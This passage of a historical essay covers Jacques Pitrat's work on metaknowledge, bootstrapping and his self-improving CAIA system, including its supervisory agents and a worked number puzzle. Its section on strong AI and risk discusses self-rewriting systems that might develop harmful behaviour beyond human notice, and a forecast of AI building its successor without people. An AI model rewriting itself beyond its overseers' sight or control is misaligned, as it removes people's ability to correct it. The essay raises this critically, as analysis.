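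In *Four figures of Parisian AI research and four questions to ask them*, Pachet and Perrot consider Pitrat's early attention to reflective systems his major contribution. They also ask whether a modern neural network could absorb metaknowledge into its architecture, or whether a system capable of introspection must represent metaknowledge explicitly, as Pitrat believed.

### Bootstrapping and Porcheron's experiment

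A system that compiles its own rules seems to need itself before it exists. Pitrat's way out was bootstrapping, which he liked to illustrate with hammers: people made better ones with the crude ones they already had. Programmers have long used the method to write a compiler in the very language that it translates:

1. They write a small compiler in machine code for a reduced version of the language, perhaps with only one kind of loop.
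2. In that reduced version they write a compiler for a larger version, and translate it with the first compiler.
3. They repeat the second step until the compiler handles the whole language.

Pitrat showed that the same method works for rules. A simple starter engine accepts only some kinds of condition and runs the rules in the order the programmer lists them. That order contains hidden instructions about what should come first. The final engine has to use metaknowledge to work out an efficient order itself.

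Marc Porcheron tested the idea in his 1990 thesis under Pitrat. A typical rule in his language was that if Y is a friend of X, Z is a friend of Y, and Z is over 20, then Z is also a friend of X. A metarule in the same notation was that if one rule adds a kind of fact that appears in another rule's conditions, the first rule influences the second. The metarule also covers a rule's influence on itself. The friendship rule both adds friendships and has them among its conditions, so the system can detect that the rule might run in a loop.

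Porcheron wrote 500 metarules. A hundred produced the starting language, and the other 400 analysed and compiled rules in the final language. They built a graph of the influences between rules, split it into connected parts and ordered them. They then determined how to run the rules efficiently, such as how much intermediate information to keep in memory. Where part of a rule base amounted to a fixed procedure, they turned it into ordinary code.

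Porcheron (2020) described the tests in *Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l’IA*, a talk at that year's tribute day. He first tried the system on about fifteen rules for diagnosing faults in a computer installation, and it ran them much faster than a conventional inference engine. Pitrat was pleased, but told him to apply the metarules to themselves.

Porcheron therefore had the system compile about forty of its own metarules, those that handled the conditions of rules. He gave them to the final engine in no particular order. The compiled metarules ran far faster than they did on a conventional engine. They also ran slightly faster than the version in the starting language, which ran on the starter engine in an order Porcheron had chosen by hand. The system could thus do without his hints about order without losing speed.

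Porcheron concludes that the system had improved itself. It did make itself faster, but Porcheron wrote the metarules, and the test covered about forty of the 500. The system did not discover new knowledge in the experiment, or better ways of discovering it. Pitrat always stressed that it was extremely difficult to find the smallest set of learning metaknowledge that would start the process. The thesis is good evidence for the value of knowledge about using knowledge, but it does not test the harder part of Pitrat's reply to Dreyfus.

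### The books of 1990 to 1995

Also in 1990, Pitrat published his main book on metaknowledge, *Métaconnaissance, futur de l'intelligence artificielle*. The 420-page book covers the philosophical, psychological and computing sides of the subject and describes how he bootstrapped MACISTE. At the front, he asks how anyone could conceive of a superior intelligence that did not reflect on the problems it was given or understand why it had succeeded or failed. He applied this idea of reflection to the book by framing its chapters with two "metaparts" about the book itself. The book became the reference for later students such as Nathalie Guin, who applied metaknowledge to teaching systems.

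Two shorter books, *Penser autrement l'informatique* (1993) and *De la machine à l'intelligence* (1995), brought these ideas to a wider public. In a 1995 article, Pitrat answered the familiar objection that a computer only does what people tell it to do. He accepted the premise, but said that researchers did not yet know how to tell a machine to behave intelligently, so he proposed telling it to behave more and more intelligently. He expected slow progress at first, with each advance speeding up the next, until AI did most of the work of building itself.

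## CAIA, the artificial AI researcher, and his work until 2019

Pitrat pursued his plan of telling a machine to behave more and more intelligently through CAIA (*Chercheur artificiel en intelligence artificielle*, or artificial AI researcher). He explained why he built it in *Artificial Beings* (2009), his last book, written in English. He was sure that machines could become more intelligent than people, but AI was developing so slowly that he doubted people could build such machines alone, and he saw AI itself as the only possible help. He therefore wanted a program that could do AI research, because it would improve itself as well as every field that uses AI.

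Pitrat based this doubt on particular weaknesses of the brain. Working memory holds about seven items, and he illustrated this with a sentence about a soldier, a woman, a dog, a cat and a mouse in which all four verbs come at the end. Nobody can follow it, although the same facts are easy to understand in another order. He argued that evolution fitted people to hunt and raise children, and that any talent for mathematics or AI is a by-product. In *N'oublions pas l'IA forte !* ("Let's not forget strong AI!"), his 2018 article for the AfIA bulletin, he called AI both the easiest science and the hardest. He wrote that reaching our level of intelligence is not very difficult, but that we have only our own limited intelligence to do it with.

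In the book he dated CAIA's initial state to 1985 and counted about 1,500 versions since then, each of which had helped to produce the next. In October 2015 he wrote on his blog that he had been developing CAIA for thirty years, which gives the same starting date. The name is probably more recent, since Lucas (2022) recalls in *La prise en compte des symétries dans CAIA* that Pitrat still called his system MACISTE around 2000. CAIA therefore seems to have grown out of the earlier metaknowledge system.

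### ALICE, MALICE and the other agents

Pitrat began with constraint satisfaction problems, such as Sudoku, crosswords and choosing a meal that suits the guests, the budget and the contents of the fridge. He modelled his work on ALICE, the program in Laurière's 1976 thesis. Its user described a finite set of candidates and the conditions a solution had to meet. ALICE drew consequences from the conditions to rule out values, a process called propagation, then chose a value for one unknown and propagated again.

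According to Quinqueton, Laurière explained the approach most clearly in his work on a successor, RABBIT. When propagation stopped narrowing the choices enough, RABBIT wrote a search program for what remained of the problem, compiled it and ran it. To choose which unknown to try first, RABBIT gave each condition a weight, highest for an equation and lowest for "is different from", and divided it by the number of unknowns involved. It started with the unknown that had the greatest total weight, since that one was the hardest to satisfy.

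MALICE, Pitrat's own solver, offered three modes. In the "intelligent" mode it reasoned its way to a solution with very little trial and error, as a person might. In the combinatorial mode it wrote, compiled and ran a search program straight away. The third mode combined the two, reasoning until only trial and error was left and then writing the program. Four other agents supervised MALICE or one another:

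| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| MALICE | Solves the problem |
| MONITOR | Checks whether MALICE is making progress or going round in circles, and chooses the next unknown to try |
| MANAGER | Allocates resources, proposes experiments, generates new problems and looks for symmetries |
| ADVISOR | Checks whether MANAGER is doing interesting tasks |
| ZEUS | Interrupts the others to check that they are working, and restarts MANAGER if necessary |

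These agents worked together, for example, to search for symmetries. A symmetry is a rearrangement of the unknowns that leaves the conditions unchanged, so it turns any solution into another. Finding symmetries in advance saves the solver from exploring equivalent cases. Lucas explains the method with a magic cube of 27 cells, in which the numbers from 1 to 27 must give the same sum in each of 15 planes of nine cells.

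MANAGER formulated the search for symmetries as a separate constraint problem, whose unknowns were the possible rearrangements, and passed it to MALICE. Using its usual methods, MALICE found 47 symmetries, which are all the rotations and reflections of a cube except the one that leaves it unchanged. MANAGER then added conditions such as "the number in cell 1 is smaller than the number in cell 9". Fourteen of these were enough to eliminate all 47 symmetries.

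MANAGER missed another kind of symmetry, which replaces every number V by 28 − V, changing the values but leaving the cells where they are. To recognise it, the program would have needed the information that the nine numbers in each plane add up to 126, since their replacements then add up to 9 × 28 − 126, which is also 126.

Pitrat valued the method because a single solver handled both a problem and a meta-problem (a problem about that problem), so he needed no further level of machinery. But he admitted in the 2018 article that many meta-problems do not take this form. For example, CAIA could find a good method for choosing which intermediate results to keep, but there was no way to be certain it was the best. Newell, Shaw and Simon had met the same obstacle in the 1960 paper that Pitrat named as the one that had marked him. They wanted their General Problem Solver to work out its own guidance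 for new kinds of problem, but only simulated this by hand.

### The Saint-Exupéry problem

In 2019 Pitrat devoted a blog post to CAIA as a mathematician. His example was a puzzle attributed to the writer and pilot Antoine de Saint-Exupéry, which Quinqueton retells. A rectangular block consists of one-centimetre cubes, and its height equals the diagonal of its base. The area of the base is 311,850 times an unknown prime number. How high is the block? With A and B for the sides of the base, C for the height and P for the prime, the conditions are:

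- A × B = 311,850 × P
- A² + B² = C²

CAIA first looked for symmetries and found one, the exchange of A and B. It then added the condition B ≤ A to avoid finding every solution twice.

It then considered which numbers were even. Since 311,850 is even, A and B cannot both be odd, which leaves three cases. If both are even, their product is a multiple of 4. But 311,850 is not a multiple of 4, so P must also be even, and is therefore 2, the only even prime.

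In the other two cases, one side is odd and so is C. The square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, so the difference between C² and the square of the odd side is a multiple of 8. This difference is the square of the even side, so the even side is a multiple of 4. A × B is then again a multiple of 4, and P is again 2.

The product A × B is therefore always 623,700. CAIA went through every pair of factors with B ≤ A and checked whether A² + B² was a perfect square.

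| A | B | C | Products to check | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Even | 30 | 0 |
| Even | Odd | Odd | 36 | 0 |
| Odd | Even | Odd | 24 | 2 |

The solutions are A = 825, B = 756, C = 1,119 and A = 1,155, B = 540, C = 1,275. The block is therefore 1,119 or 1,275 centimetres high.

CAIA had made many other deductions along the way. It numbered each new condition and afterwards kept only those the result depended on as its explanation. The first useful one after the symmetry condition was number 22, the division into three cases.

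The published human proof is shorter and avoids trial and error, but it introduces three numbers that do not appear in the puzzle. Pitrat found CAIA's solution clearer. Its reasoning is easier to follow because it uses only odd and even numbers and remainders, but it ends with 90 checks, which a computer does instantly and a person would find tedious. One example cannot show that CAIA's explanations of mathematics are generally better than people's.

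CAIA also received the puzzle in a formal language, so it did not have to translate words into equations. Pitrat knew how hard that step could be. On his blog he discussed a riddle in which one mathematician knows the product of two whole numbers between 2 and 100, another knows their sum, and each works out the numbers from the other's remarks. If neither mathematician knows about the upper limit of 100, there is a second solution, although its numbers are also below 100. Pitrat concluded that formalising problems was too intelligent a task to leave to humans, but he had postponed it to a later stage of CAIA.

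### The "lives" of CAIA

Pitrat (2008), in *A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist*, reported that CAIA had worked on its own for several weeks. He compared the results of one such "life" with those of human AI researchers. According to *Artificial Beings*, each life lasted more than three million seconds, or about 35 days, on an ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory. Pitrat did not intervene or even watch.

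During a "life", or run, CAIA created methods for solving problems, tested them, invented new problems and examined why a method had not found a better solution. It located faulty instructions and broke out of endless loops, and no bug ever stopped it, but Pitrat still had to correct the bugs and interpret the experiments. He ended each life after about a month because by then he had more than enough ideas for improvements.

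CAIA was autonomous while it ran, but Pitrat led the development from one version to the next. It also did only part of a scientist's work. Pitrat noted drily that it did not yet publish papers, apply for grants or advise junior researchers. But he reported in 2018 that when CAIA wrote a module to replace one of his, the new one often gave better results.

### Consciousness and conscience

The French word *conscience* means both consciousness and moral conscience, and Pitrat claimed that CAIA had a form of each. He had not planned either, and noticed only when the system began to work well that some of the mechanisms it needed resembled them.

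Pitrat used "consciousness" to mean a program's ability to observe what it knew and what it was doing. Sabah (2022) explains in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat* that CAIA kept its knowledge in declarative form, so it could examine all of it. It also kept track of which functions had called which, so it could stop at any step, record the state of its work and continue undisturbed. Pitrat pointed out that people can't do this. Someone who stops to write down a good idea often loses their train of thought.

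With these records, CAIA could give an explanation, which lists the steps that justify a solution, and a "meta-explanation", which gives the reasons for trying those steps. Pitrat had felt the lack of meta-explanations in mathematics lessons. For example, a standard proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the number n! + 1, but teachers rarely say how anyone came to think of it.

CAIA could search among methods as well as values. Sabah gives the example of finding positive whole numbers m and n, both below 10¹⁸, for which 4m + 3n² = 817,401,078,957,542,034. Trying values of n could take up to a billion steps. CAIA deduced that n had to be even, which makes the left side a multiple of 4. The right side is not, so there is no solution.

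None of this implies that CAIA felt anything. Pitrat wrote that he had never understood how a program could represent qualia, the felt qualities of sensations, such as redness. When he said that an artificial being "thinks", he meant only that it processes data to help determine what it will do. Prade and Haton likewise take its consciousness to be the ability to examine its own operation and learn from its failures. This ability is useful, but the book's subtitle, *The Conscience of a Conscious Machine*, suggests much more.

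Pitrat used "conscience" to mean the ability to judge results and choices, which CAIA needed to run alone. It had to decide whether a problem it had invented was worth keeping and which waiting task to do first. Sabah extends the idea to safety by proposing a robust module that watches over the whole system. The module would have values that the system cannot change and principles that delay or forbid dangerous operations, such as permanently deleting components that have long worked well. Sabah does not separate Pitrat's position from his own here. He also mentions that Isaac Asimov's robot stories suggest that no fixed set of laws can foresee every situation, which is a problem for his own proposal.

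### Strong AI, the singularity and risk

Pitrat wrote most fully about the future in his 2018 article. The editor had asked him to discuss the next ten years, but Pitrat discussed the next hundred. He defined strong AI as general systems that would outperform people in every domain. He did not expect a breakthrough within a decade and thought nobody could predict its consequences. When he first encountered computers in 1958, people expected them to solve differential equations and calculate wages.

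Pitrat listed abilities that an artificial system could have and people lack. It could observe any part of its own reasoning, make copies of itself to compare small variations, and replace any of its modules, including those that do the replacing. He recommended making a backup before any such replacement. Because a copy would survive a failed experiment, the system could also take risks that would be unacceptable for a person.

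Pitrat used "singularity" for the point at which AI would develop by itself. Ganascia contrasts him with Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, two well-known writers on the subject. Pitrat set no dates and did not speculate about a world after humanity. He expected progress to depend on people's ability to program machines correctly, whereas others relied on the growth of computing power.

Pitrat wrote only briefly about the dangers of AI. He wrote that people should not fixate on AI systems seizing power, because those who fear this assume the systems' intelligence will resemble ours. Evolution favoured domineering and aggressive creatures, but he saw no reason to give machines such behaviour. He did think people would have to get used to living with beings more intelligent than themselves.

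This addresses only the fear that machines will inherit human aggression. The same article describes systems that rewrite any part of themselves and contain too much knowledge for anyone but their creator to understand. It also sets the goal of eliminating all knowledge of human origin. Such a system might develop harmful behaviour that nobody had given it, and Pitrat did not discuss how people would notice or stop it. He thought it irresponsible to refuse the effort that strong AI required on the grounds that it was too complex.

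### Work that nobody could judge

Pitrat also explained why so few people did this kind of research. Baron and Grandbastien report that, in a blog post of May 2017 and in the 2018 article, he said a system like CAIA needed at least half of a researcher's time for many years. University staff have teaching and administration to do, and public research careers require frequent publications, but much of the work on a large system is tedious and does not deserve a paper.

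Evaluation was a deeper problem, because reviewers normally ask whether a new program performs better than the old one. In a bootstrap, the results may stay the same while the system needs less knowledge from its author, and only the author sees the difference. Reviewers also could not read the 14,000 rules that CAIA contained by 2018, many of which it had created itself. Pitrat added that a bootstrap "hates perfection", since it is pointless to polish a module that will be used once to produce its replacement. He concluded that such work can be judged properly only when it is finished.

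The difficulty is real, but accepting this conclusion means outsiders must take decades of progress on trust. In the meantime, the share of the system that no longer came from Pitrat would have been a fair measure. Yseop's *Seminar with Jacques Pitrat the father of symbolic AI*, an undated post on the software company's blog, reports that CAIA had written about 15% of its own modules. The post seems to describe the lecture on strong AI that Pitrat gave at Sorbonne University in November 2018. It also reports that CAIA could solve 230 families of problems, usually better than specialised algorithms, though it does not name the algorithms. Pitrat told the audience that the singularity was still very far off, and that researchers should also pursue "quick wins" such as deep learning.

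After more than thirty years, most of CAIA's modules still came from Pitrat. Its problems also remained close to the field where it had started, although he had begun to add arithmetic. Prade and Haton judge that it was nearer to a "super ALICE" than to a human brain. Pitrat had no wish to copy the brain, but he did want a general researcher, so the comparison to ALICE is the more damaging part of their judgment.

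By 2026, language models were doing some of the work that Pitrat had intended for CAIA. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* describes a system for automating the whole research cycle, which produces better papers with newer models and more computing power for experiments. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) sees a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement, though as a co-founder of Anthropic he has a stake in the matter. Pitrat was right that AI could help build AI, and he was much too cautious if Clark's forecast is close to correct. But this help came from neural networks, which he had counted among the methods that bring quick results. They store what they have learned as numerical weights, whereas Pitrat thought a system had to hold its knowledge in a form it could read and rewrite.

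### Death, tributes and RefPerSys

Pitrat died on 14 October 2019, aged 85. On 6 March 2020 AfIA held a tribute day on the Jussieu campus in Paris, together with LIP6 and Sorbonne University's AI centre, where former students and colleagues spoke about his career and research. The *Revue Ouverte d'Intelligence Artificielle* published a special issue of thirteen articles in 2022, three of them on CAIA. Its editors, Baron and Grandbastien, closed with a quotation from his blog post of October 2015. He had written of the bootstrap, "I don't have another 55 years in which to complete it", and he hoped that other researchers would continue the work.

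In February 2016, Pitrat gave CAIA's code to Basile Starynkevitch, a software engineer who had written his thesis under Fouet and attended the Metaknowledge team's meetings. In *From CAIA to RefPerSys*, Starynkevitch (2020) counted 506,558 lines, almost all in the programming language C, and CAIA had generated all the C code. The only programs CAIA used but had not written were the Linux operating system and GCC, the compiler that turns C into machine code.

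Starynkevitch's software estimated that CAIA's C code would have taken 138 person-years to develop, but it used a formula meant for code that people write. CAIA produced the C by translating its rules, much as a compiler translates a program, and Pitrat had written many of those rules.

Starynkevitch published CAIA's code and got it to run, but he found it awkward. One generated file contained an error, the user interface resembled a text editor that handled one line at a time, and the program could not request more memory as it ran, which he called a design mistake. Pitrat had told him that CAIA used only a small part of C and so did not depend much on the GCC compiler, but Starynkevitch found that it used about 80% of GCC's optimisation steps and would run perhaps 30% slower without them.

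Starynkevitch chose to build a successor on new foundations. RefPerSys (Reflexive Persistent System) is free software written in C++, with contributions from two volunteers in India. He hopes to apply it beyond constraint solving, for example to health. In March 2020 he described it as early work in progress. It could already save its data and reload them at the next start, but it did not yet have a mechanism for scheduling its tasks. The parts closest to Pitrat's ideas, rules about rules and the generation of most of its own code, were still planned.
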